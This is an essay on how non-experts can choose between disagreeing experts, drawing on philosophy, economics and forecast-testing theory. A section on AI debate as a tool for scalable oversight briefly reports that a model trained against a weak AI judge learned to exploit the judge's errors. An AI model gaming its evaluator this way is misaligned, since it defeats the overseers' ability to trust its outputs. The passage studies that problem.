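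In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) proposes a test that demands less of the novice, who can watch for "dialogic irrationality". This means repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier then repeats that there are no such fossils, and a listener who knows no palaeontology can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

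However, a novice can use this test to catch only experts whose replies don't even look like rational responses. Anderson grants that if the denier had said that two of the animals were reptiles, his reply would have had the form of a rational response, but not the content. Similarly, the patient could fault Dr Allen for ignoring a question about frailty, but not for answering it wrongly.

### Can non-experts pick the right side of a debate?

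Researchers have tested how well people judge a question after hearing better-informed debaters argue about it, mostly to learn whether people could use such debates to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a typical experiment, two debaters defend opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. For comparison, other judges hear a single adviser, who defends the right answer only half the time.

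Early results from debate were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters, most of them experienced in competitive debating, had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and got better results from AI debaters. Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% after a debate.

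Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. People were still overconfident afterwards, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

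In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in several versions of the experiment. The topics were unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, which explains why accuracy before the debates was below 50%.

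| Experiment | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (60% without help) | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before and after | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The COVID-19 experiment's results for single advisers fit the earlier finding that a convincing explanation is weak evidence. Based on the results Rahman and colleagues report, people ended up agreeing with the adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Someone who was 80% confident that an adviser was right, and then found it convincing, should therefore become only about 84% confident. Part of that small gain would come from what people already knew about COVID-19.

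Debate helped more, but the highest scores came from experiments where judges could see quotations they knew were genuine, which gave them something to check. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judges had only the arguments, and individually they did little better than chance after a debate. But when the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further, so a patient who brings relatives to a consultation might do best to ask each of them privately.

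Experiments with AI judges show more clearly how much depends on whether the judge checks what it is told. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge the answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge checked less after the critic responded and treated its disagreement as testimony. A patient listening to two oncologists has little choice but to treat what they say as testimony too.

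She might learn more if the oncologists stopped debating and worked out exactly where they differ. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares these approaches using AI judges. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the advisers resolved their disagreement step by step instead of debating, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

An opponent seems to matter most when a speaker is practised at persuasion. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive AI debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar effect during training. A model that practised satisfying a weaker AI judge soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, but the judge stayed accurate when the model also faced a critic.

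None of this quite tests Goldman's inference from performance to expertise. In the experiments with AI debaters, both sides were usually copies of the same model, so a judge who concluded that the winner knew more would have been mistaken. Judges did better because the right answer was easier to defend. Dr Allen and Dr Brook may differ in both knowledge and debating skill, and the patient cannot tell which difference she is seeing. They may also both be wrong, whereas one of the AI debaters always argued for the right answer.

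### Counting the experts who agree

The patient could instead ask more oncologists and side with the majority. How much she should learn from this depends on whether they reached their opinions independently. Suppose she starts with even odds that she should have both drugs, and that Dr Allen gives the right answer to such questions 80% of the time. Dr Allen is four times as likely to recommend both drugs if she should have them as if she should not, so his recommendation raises the odds to 4 to 1. If an equally reliable colleague independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the colleague copies Dr Allen, they stay at 4 to 1.

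Goldman derives this from Bayes' theorem. The patient multiplies the odds she had after hearing Dr Allen by the chance that the colleague agrees if Dr Allen is right, divided by the chance that he agrees if Dr Allen is wrong.

| How the colleague decides | Agrees if Dr Allen is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the patient independently | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
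| Reads Dr Allen's notes critically | 95% | 50% | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Always copies her | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Copies her 40% of the time, at random | 40% | 40% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The last row shows that agreement from a colleague who often disagrees may still add no evidence. It adds evidence only if he would have been less likely to agree had Dr Allen been wrong. The second row shows that he can meet this condition even if he starts by reading her reasons, as long as he thinks of objections she missed and agrees only after finding that they fail.

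Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes to show why a novice shouldn't just count how many people agree. A thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, just as a rumour does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it. A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If three doctors recommend taking both drugs but two of them copied the third, while two others independently advise against it, the odds that the majority is right are 4 to 16, a probability of only 20%.

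But the patient seldom knows who copied whom. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people can assume experts formed their views independently until they have reason to doubt it. Goldman disagrees, because experts in one field often learn from the same people even if they never influence each other. Dr Allen and her colleague, for example, may both have trained under a professor who gave paclitaxel to every patient.

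In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) objects that agreement can still count even when it is not independent. He argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

Copying can be informative, as a small change to the medical case shows. Suppose the patient thinks Dr Allen is equally likely to be a good oncologist, who is right 90% of the time, or a mediocre one, who is right 60% of the time. Dr Allen's recommendation alone then gives odds of 3 to 1 that she is right. Now suppose her colleague knows how good she is, and would copy a good oncologist 90% of the time but a mediocre one only 30% of the time. If he copies her, the odds rise to about 4.7 to 1. Although he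 has not examined the patient, his decision to copy Dr Allen is evidence that she is a good oncologist.

This is consistent with the calculation, because such a colleague is more likely to agree when Dr Allen is right, but it shows that we can't infer that his opinion is worthless just because he copied her. That inference is safer when people copy whatever is already popular, which economists call an information cascade. Each person sensibly follows those who went before and sets aside what she knows herself, so even a very large majority may reflect the knowledge of a few. Coady uses the literature on cascades to show what he thinks is true in Goldman's principle.

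### Credentials, interests and a web search

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. A medical school certifies students who have mastered the methods it considers fundamental and believe what it considers the basic facts. The patient therefore learns from Dr Allen's degree that other experts approve of her, which helps only if those experts are reliable. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials.

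Credentials can still separate an oncologist from a herbalist. Anderson ranks people by their scientific standing, starting with laypeople and rising through people with a first degree in science, scientists trained in the field, and those who publish in it regularly, to the field's leaders. She thinks the weight of their testimony rises especially steeply once they are active in research. But the patient's two oncologists may well have the same rank.

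A difference in the experts' interests may be easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The study does not show which conclusions were wrong, and companies may have chosen to sponsor research on their more promising drugs. Still, if Dr Allen took money from a company that sells paclitaxel and Dr Brook did not, the patient would have a reason to prefer Dr Brook's advice, other things being equal.

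A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for her to notice. Goldman points out that researchers who compete for funding may get used to exaggerating the strength of their evidence, particularly to outsiders. This could affect both oncologists' advice even if neither had taken any money, because both may have learned from the same exaggerated papers.

Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman about what laypeople can find out. Her concern is democracy, where citizens vote on policies that depend on science they cannot assess. She thinks that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whether a scientist has expertise, is honest and answers to other scientists. Signs of dishonesty include taking quotations out of context and repeatedly misrepresenting opponents. Scientists avoid accountability if they refuse to share data for no good reason, or take their ideas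 to the press before other experts have seen them. Anderson thinks citizens should then check whether the trustworthy experts agree, and suspend judgment until they do.

Anderson tested this on global warming, using only the first few results of a simple web search and the prominent links in them. Through Wikipedia, she found a survey of peer-reviewed climate papers. Three-quarters of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused climate change, a quarter took no position, and none rejected it. She concludes that Americans who doubted the consensus could have discovered it. She blames irresponsible media, social networks divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with one's values.

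This method suits the patient's question less well. She may find online that most oncologists favour giving both drugs, but Dr Brook may agree with them about most patients. The dispute is over whether she is too frail, and nobody has surveyed the experts about that. Suspending judgment is also a poor option when treatment starts on Monday.

### Levy's case against the criteria

Levy argues that novices cannot use these signs of expertise to settle a dispute in which both sides appear to have experts, because applying them in such a dispute requires the expertise that novices lack. He does not deny that these are the right signs, or that people use them.

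Agreement among experts is hard for a novice to evaluate. Climate sceptics often concede that most climate scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know whether the scientists are independent enough of one another. Complete independence would be a bad sign, since scientists rely on colleagues for data and methods and on other fields for theories. The healthy amount of reliance differs between fields, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field well can judge it. Counting citations does not help, because the sceptics can say that journals exclude them.

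Judging experts by their interests raises a similar difficulty. Oil companies have paid some climate sceptics, but the sceptics reply that climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige. A common answer is that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy replies that overturning it would take years of work and the help of many laboratories, which a dissenter might struggle to get even if she were right. He does not think the pressures on the two sides are equal, but he argues that a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust cannot show that they differ.

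Both sides also have credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the people Levy calls merchants of doubt, who deliberately spread false narratives. Such groups also set up their own institutions and prizes. If the novice asks a higher expert which credentials count, she must first decide which higher expert to trust.

Levy compares the novice with an expert who judges questions outside her field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A specialist in the evolution of viruses, for example, usually lacks the competence to say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Learning that an opinion came from trespassing undermines the justification for believing it. A novice who decides between disputing experts is also judging matters outside her competence, and with even less training. Levy concludes that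 the novice's verdict is at least as unreliable as the trespassing expert's, and that philosophers who offer her criteria for choosing between experts are encouraging her to trespass.

In his view, the criteria can only extend trust that someone already has. A person who trusts a university also trusts the people to whom it gives degrees. A climate sceptic reasons the same way from the institutions he trusts. He may have checked credentials already, and checking them more carefully would not correct him. The criteria therefore cannot supply the ground Goldman wanted for saying that one novice trusts well and another badly.

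Levy would rather change the environment than instruct the novice. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the people who sold them food, societies developed regulations and trade associations to replace personal reputation. He wants similar mechanisms to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts more prominent than charlatans. He admits that they could give governments or companies too much power. Medical licensing already works somewhat like this. If the law keeps quacks out of hospitals, the patient does not have to tell a surgeon from a quack herself, although she must trust those who issue the licences.

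### Cognitive islands and a reply to Levy

Levy's argument is stronger against the hope that novices can settle public controversies than as an account of expert advice in general, because he deliberately discusses disputes that have lasted. He remarks that a dispute tends not to persist when everyone can plainly see the track record, so the criteria have already failed in the cases he considers. Dr Allen and Dr Brook, by contrast, are probably both sincere, and neither has hired anyone to make the other look corrupt.

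The comparison with trespassing also goes too far. A patient who learns that only Dr Allen takes money from a drug company has not judged whether paclitaxel is right for her, any more than a juror who learns that a witness was elsewhere has judged who committed the crime. She cannot say exactly how much the money matters, but if she knows of no other difference between the doctors, she can reasonably lean slightly towards Dr Brook. Levy concedes that choosing between experts arguably takes less expertise than answering their question from scratch.

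The most important reply is that some trust begins with results that novices can see. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if it produces such results and "subtle" if it does not. He can barely understand what aeronautical engineers say, but he can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell that their reactors work. So a novice can trust the engineers, and through them the physicists. Goldman similarly suggests that experts who have proved themselves can vouch for others. This is still an extension of trust, as Levy says, but it starts from results the novice can see.

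Such a chain supports trust in a field more than trust in any one member. Levy mentions William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Working reactors are a reason to trust physics, but they do not show whether Happer is right about the climate. Climate science draws heavily on physics, so he is hard to dismiss as an outsider. Nguyen would add that someone with reason to trust a field has some reason to trust its rankings of its own members. That counts against an isolated dissenter, but it does not help a patient choose between two oncologists whom their colleagues respect equally.

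Some fields may have no such chain. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if novices cannot test its experts and no field that they can test depends on it. Only an expert can recognise another expert in such a field. He thinks that morality and the appreciation of art are likely examples. On an island, bad judgment can reinforce itself even when no one is lazy or malicious. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for a wise moral adviser will probably choose one who shares his errors, and the adviser will then confirm them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He thinks advice can still be useful on an island, because people whose judgment is already fairly good can help one another.

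Medicine is not an island, because patients can see that antibiotics cure infections and that surgeons set broken bones. But isolation comes in degrees, and Nguyen calls fields whose tests are obscure or slow "cognitive swamps". His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders found very hard to check until it failed. Dr Allen and Dr Brook disagree about whether a second drug helps women as frail as this patient, and that question is more like those in a swamp than like whether a broken bone has been set. The answer may be visible only in the records of hundreds of such women, which take an expert to read.

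## Can a track record show a novice who is an expert?

The patient choosing between Dr Allen and Dr Brook would like to know which of them has been right more often. But to score their past answers, she seems to need the correct answers, which a novice doesn't have. Goldman raises this difficulty before arguing that a novice can overcome it.

### Goldman's eclipse

His solution depends on waiting until novices can check a prediction for themselves. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, so the prediction was esoteric for them. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it was true. The prediction will then be exoteric, without anyone having had to learn astronomy.

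A novice can then find out who made the prediction. One success might be luck. But if the same person repeatedly makes claims that novices cannot assess at the time and that later prove true, Goldman thinks novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they don't know what it is. Few people alive now can expect to see 2130, but anyone can check astronomers' predictions of earlier eclipses.

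Repairs can provide the same kind of evidence. A car owner who has no idea what will stop his car from stalling can still tell whether it stalls after a mechanic replaces a part. Goldman adds that the repaired system should recover faster than an untreated one. A mechanic easily meets this condition because cars do not mend themselves. But a healer whose patients all recover from colds within two weeks may have contributed nothing, since colds get better on their own.

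A few confirmed experts can lead a novice to many others. Goldman thinks it plausible that if a surgeon's operations visibly succeed, the surgeons she trains have comparable knowledge and methods. The novice can also ask her which other surgeons are good, including those she did not train. Both inferences are weaker than the one from her successful operations to her own expertise. Goldman notes that some experts teach better than others or set stricter standards for their students, so the novice should also find out about the training. A surgeon who has shown that she can set bones is also a better judge of other surgeons than of Dr Allen's views on paclitaxel.

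### Lucky records

Suppose someone correctly predicts for ten months in a row whether the stock market will rise or fall. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance of ten correct guesses is 1 in 1,024. But if 10,000 people are guessing, about ten of them will have perfect records by chance, and those are the people a novice is likely to hear about.

Suppose the 10,000 also include ten real experts who are never wrong. After ten months, about 20 people will have perfect records, and a novice who picks one of them has only an even chance of picking an expert. After 20 months, she can be about 99.9% sure, because a guesser has less than one chance in a million of being right every time. She can also protect herself by choosing a forecaster first and counting only the calls he makes afterwards. The colour-blind woman did this when she tested her friend with the red and green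 balls, so ten correct answers were strong evidence.

Goldman points out that many questions put to experts have far more than two possible answers. A doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to choose among indefinitely many sequences of steps. If only one medicine in a thousand would work, choosing it by luck would be about as hard as guessing correctly ten times in a row whether the stock market will rise or fall. But a correct choice is less impressive when more of the options would have worked, as when a dozen antibiotics would cure the same infection.

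### Brake pads and credence goods

A treatment can also succeed without having been necessary. In Levy's example, a mechanic recommends and fits new brake pads, and they work well. This is evidence that he can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The driver could ask how often her friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but her friends may drive differently or on different roads. For a fair comparison, she would have to assign many drivers to mechanics at random.

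Economists call services like this credence goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973 to distinguish what a buyer can judge before buying, what she can judge afterwards, and what she may be unable to judge even then. One service can involve all three. A driver can compare mechanics' prices before choosing one and feel afterwards whether the brakes work, but still not know whether she needed new pads.

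*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) describes three ways a seller can exploit this ignorance: providing more than the buyer needs (overtreatment), providing too little (undertreatment), or charging for more than he provided (overcharging). It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's family member. Perhaps surgeons are less inclined to recommend needless operations to people who can question them, though physicians may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

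Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel measured overtreatment more directly in a field experiment, *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017). They sent one man to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. His tooth decay had not gone beyond the enamel and should not have been filled, according to both the Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers. Each dentist examined him, looked at the same X-ray, and gave a recommendation and a cost estimate. Fifty of them, or 28%, recommended treatment he did not need. They proposed between one and six fillings, in at least 13 different teeth, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs.

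If the man had accepted one of these recommendations, his teeth would probably have felt fine afterwards, and he might have concluded that the dentist was good. The researchers note that a needless filling can raise the risk of later decay, but if he had needed another filling years later, he would have had no reason to blame the first.

Dentists with more free time recommended more unnecessary treatment. Each additional day of waiting for an appointment lowered the likelihood of overtreatment by more than a percentage point. Dentists who displayed their price level, as Swiss rules require, also recommended significantly less unnecessary treatment. A patient could notice both signs without knowing any dentistry, but they indicate only how likely overtreatment is.

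On some visits, the man mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was expecting another diagnosis. This made no significant difference to how often dentists recommended needless treatment. A similar signal helped in Chinese hospitals, where students posing as patients complained of flu-like symptoms. The share who were prescribed antibiotics fell from 64% to 39% when the students indicated that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what a patient can know in advance. General information about flu applies to every patient who has it, but nobody can tell whether a particular tooth needs filling without examining it.

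Some of the 50 dentists may have been mistaken or overcautious rather than dishonest. A taxi driver's needless detour is harder to excuse, because it rarely benefits the passenger. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), written by one of the researchers, describes how five undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens. Three at a time, they took separate taxis to the same destination, leaving a minute or two apart and carrying hidden GPS loggers. One passenger only named the destination, in Greek. The second added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English.

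Detours were about twice as long for the two passengers who said they did not know the city. Drivers also overcharged about 20% of the English speakers and about 5% of the Greek speakers, who would probably have known the national fare rules. Most drivers were honest, and even the dishonest ones generally took their passengers where they wanted to go, so a stranger who counted only successful arrivals would have given nearly every driver a perfect record.

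The researchers' data also show how a short record can mislead. After 174 rides, they reported that drivers seemed to cheat rich-looking passengers more. They had twice as many rides by the published version, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), and concluded that a passenger's apparent income seemed to have no effect.

In both experiments, the researchers could score the experts because they had independent information about the right answer. Passengers can sometimes get this information too, and Balafoutas suggests that they follow the route on a phone. He also suggests asking a mechanic to put the old parts in the boot, which would show that the mechanic had replaced them, but not that they were worn out. The dental patient would need other dentists to tell him which recommendations were correct, and would then be relying on their testimony.

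Even experts may be unable to judge some track records. According to studies that Levy cites, the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the mostly wealthy OECD countries. But other research suggests that overall mortality tends to fall during recessions, and nobody has resolved the apparent conflict. So if an economist predicted in 2008 that the recession would increase deaths, a novice cannot easily tell whether the prediction was right.

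### Passing a test without knowing anything

Records are also harder to score when experts give probabilities. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry. The usual test is whether she is calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts 70%, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. However, in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test, whatever the weather does, by choosing his forecasts partly at random.

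Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate the problem with a simpler test, which compares a forecaster's average forecast with the share of days on which it rains. Each day, an ignorant forecaster compares the total of his past forecasts, counting 100% as one day of rain, with the number of rainy days so far. He forecasts 100% if his total is too low, 0% if it is too high, and 50% if the two are equal. The two never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

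A forecaster who is often certain of rain on dry days is unimpressive, so a tester might set a stricter test. For example, she could start with a benchmark that treats each day's weather as a fair coin toss. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days, and the benchmark gives each a probability of 1 in 1,024. A forecaster passes if he gave the sequence that occurred a higher probability than that.

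*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) explains how an ignorant forecaster can pass a test like this. He picks one of the 1,024 sequences at random, says it will not happen, and gives each of the others a probability of 1 in 1,023. He fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

Better tests have the same weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test in a broad class, whatever the outcomes. Tests in this class end after a fixed number of observations, assess only the forecasts made along the way, and reliably pass anyone who reports the true probabilities.

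Olszewski and Sandroni later proved a more general theorem about tests that meet two conditions:

- Whatever the true probabilities are, a forecaster who reports them passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
- The verdict at any time depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to that time.

For any such test and any δ with 0 < δ ≤ 1 − ε, someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject can randomize their forecasts so as to pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever the outcomes and however much data the tester collects. For example, if true experts pass at least 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass at least 94% of the time.

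The proof treats forecasting as a game. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and wants the ignorant forecaster to fail. If she had to reveal her plan first, including the odds of any random choices in it, he could announce those odds as his forecast. They would be the true probabilities, so he would pass with a probability of at least 1 − ε. According to the minimax theorem of game theory, if certain technical requirements are met, a player who can choose at random does essentially as well without seeing his opponent's plan as he would after seeing it. The second condition on the test, together with a restriction to suitably chosen forecasts, ensures that these requirements are met. The forecaster therefore has some random way of choosing forecasts that works against every plan, and so against any weather.

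The guarantee that protects true experts also makes the test vulnerable. The tester has ruled nothing out as a possible truth and refuses to fail anyone who might be reporting the truth, so every plan the opponent could choose has a forecast that would pass.

### Ways round the theorems

The tester could drop the second condition by asking for a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible sequence of earlier outcomes. She could then reject a theory partly for its predictions about situations that have not arisen. Some tests of this kind, including the one in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), reliably accept the truth, and no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing them.

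However, a test that can expose an ignorant forecaster may take a very long time to do so. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if a test reliably accepts every possible truth, an ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection until any date he chooses in advance. He may fail eventually, but a novice has to decide before then whether to trust him.

The tester could also keep the test secret, since the theorems assume that the forecaster knows it or correctly anticipates it. Even a forecaster who knows the test may find it impractical to fake a record. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only if he can solve computationally difficult problems. Alternatively, the tester could offer a contract whose payments depend on what happens. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023)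 shows that when experts can gather more information, it is easier to design a contract that experts will accept and charlatans will reject.

The most useful way for a novice to get around the theorems is to know something about what could be true. A test that accepts every possible truth would have to allow for a world in which eclipses, Goldman's example, happen at random, so it could not fail an astronomer just for saying that each day has a small chance of one. A novice who already knows that experts can predict eclipses to the day can require dates and fail anyone who will not give them. The theorems therefore do not undermine Goldman's argument for eclipses. They matter more for subjects such as recessions, where even the best expert may have to give probabilities and a novice cannot tell how precise those should be.

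In the simplest case, the novice knows that one of two theories is true and that the data will almost certainly show which. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true has to pick one. If real experts pass the novice's test 95% of the time, this forecaster cannot guarantee himself more than a 52.5% chance of passing.

Not every limit helps. If the novice knows only that the daily chance of rain is always between 20% and 80%, an ignorant forecaster can still pass. If she knows that it is never between 40% and 60%, then with enough data she can use a test that he cannot be sure of passing. Forecasts near 50% are a good way to hedge, and only the second limit rules them out. Pomatto's more general result is that a set of permitted theories is testable exactly when some weighted average of them differs sufficiently from every theory in the set.

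Comparing rivals requires no such prior knowledge. *Comparative Testing of Experts* shows that a test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. Suppose one forecaster says every day that there is an 80% chance of rain, her rival always says 50%, and it rains on 16 of 20 days. Her forecasts gave rain 1.6 times the probability that his did, and dry weather 0.4 times. Multiplying these ratios across all 20 days (1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴) shows that the record is about 47 times as probable on her forecasts as on his.

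If she reports the true probabilities, the chance that her rival ever gets 100 times ahead on this measure is at most 1%, whatever strategy he uses. But the test assumes that at least one of them is informed. If neither is, the winner may just have been luckier.

This comparison also requires outcomes that test both forecasts. Whether it rains tests two weather forecasts at once, but a patient who receives one treatment never learns what the other would have done. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem for a decision-maker and an adviser, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more. An observer sees both recommendations, but only the result of the decision-maker's choice. If both recommend what they think best, the observer cannot tell from the data whether following the adviser would have turned out better.

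The observer can do better if both are trying to win the comparison. She can score each observation and average the scores over a long period to identify the better-informed of the two, provided they commit at the same time. If one responds to the other, no such scoring test works in general, although one exists for choices between a safe and a risky option when the adviser goes first. A second oncologist often knows what the first recommended, so a patient would do better to get both recommendations before either doctor hears the other's.

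Even a test that identifies the expert could lead to worse decisions. Babichenko proves that when there are two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed person and secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions. Choosing at random would already secure half. If doctors cared only about winning such a comparison, their patients could receive worse treatment.

### Which records can a novice use?

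Track records are most useful to a novice in fields where experts make many definite predictions and anyone can soon see whether they were right. Eclipse prediction and machine repair meet these conditions. So does setting broken bones, as long as the novice knows roughly how bones heal without treatment. Daily weather forecasts usually come as probabilities, but there are enough of them for a patient novice to compare two forecasters.

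Track records are much less useful for prevention and maintenance, because a novice can see the result but not what would have happened otherwise. They are also of little use for rare events, such as financial crises, or for policies whose effects experts still dispute.

An expert can have a usable record for some claims but not for others. A mechanic who has repaired dozens of cars that would not start probably also knows when brake pads are worn. His repairs are good evidence that he is competent, but weaker evidence that he will tell a customer when her pads are fine. The finding about dentists with free appointments suggests that honesty matters as well as competence.

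Dr Allen and Dr Brook could keep records of how their patients fared, but these would take a long time to become informative. Suppose the cancer came back within two years in 70% of Dr Allen's patients and 80% of Dr Brook's. Each doctor would need about 290 patients, all followed for two years, to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. And if Dr Brook treated more frail women, his results might look worse even if his advice were better.

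## Is it rational to believe an expert one cannot check?

Even if the patient never learns whether Dr Allen or Dr Brook has the better record, she knows that both trained as oncologists and that she did not. Hardwig thinks this kind of knowledge can make it rational to believe an expert whose evidence one has never seen and could not follow.

### Hardwig's formula

His formula is that a layman has good reasons to believe a proposition if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The patient has not read the trials of carboplatin, but she may have good reasons to believe that her physician knows what they found. If she does, the formula implies that she has good reasons to believe that carboplatin is right for her.

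A patient must have good reasons for trusting her physician. Hardwig says that the layman needs reason to believe the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. He distinguishes having good reasons for this belief from having some reason, and from merely holding it. A patient who trusts a stranger because he is wearing a white coat has at most some reason to believe he has done the inquiry.

Hardwig defends the formula by arguing that if every belief needed the believer's own evidence, most beliefs would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. He finds this paradoxical. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that believing experts can be rational. A charlatan's customer could make the same argument, so the patient cannot use it to decide whether to believe this physician.

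### Is an expert's word evidence?

Hardwig claims that the layman's reasons are not evidence for the proposition itself. He uses "evidence" to mean roughly anything that helps establish that the proposition is true. The trial results help establish that carboplatin works, but he thinks the patient's reasons show only that her physician knows what she is talking about.

He makes two main arguments. First, the case for carboplatin gets no stronger when the patient learns that her physician has evidence for it. Second, a chain of people who rely on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth by investigating what other people believe.

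Both points seem right about the evidence that medicine as a whole has. A researcher reviewing the case for carboplatin would count the trials, and not the patients who had heard of them. But the patient is asking what she should believe. If she starts with even odds that carboplatin is right for her, and a physician who is right 95% of the time tells her it is, she should become 95% confident. The physician's statement is therefore evidence for her in the ordinary sense of the word.

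Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects what he calls Hardwig's "no-evidence thesis". He proposes that if a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a belief, that is itself evidence for the belief.

Moretti's *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* supports this with a proof. The proof is useful because support does not always carry over from one step to the next. Learning that a playing card is black makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, and the ace of spades is an ace, but a black card is no more likely to be an ace than any other card. Similarly, the physician's statement might support the claim that she has evidence, and her having evidence might support the claim about carboplatin, without the statement supporting the claim about carboplatin.

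Moretti uses a theorem by Shogenji and Roche, which shows that support does carry over under a further condition. Once the patient knows whether the physician has good evidence, hearing the physician's statement must not make the claim about carboplatin any less likely. This condition normally holds. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 30% chance that her physician has good evidence for carboplatin. The drug is 95% likely to be right if the physician has such evidence and 40% likely if not, so her confidence in it is 56.5%. When the physician recommends carboplatin, she raises her estimate that the physician has good evidence to 80%, and her confidence in the drug rises to 84%.

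Hardwig could reply that he meant evidence for a community rather than for each of its members. Moretti accepts that the no-evidence thesis would then be true, but it would be much less interesting, because it would no longer contradict a court that treats an expert's testimony as evidence. The reply would also leave Hardwig with a problem that Almassi raised. Experts depend on one another's word, as the 99 physicists did. If testimony is not evidence, an oncologist who learned the trial results from colleagues has no evidence for what she tells her patient, and the patient is wrong to think she does.

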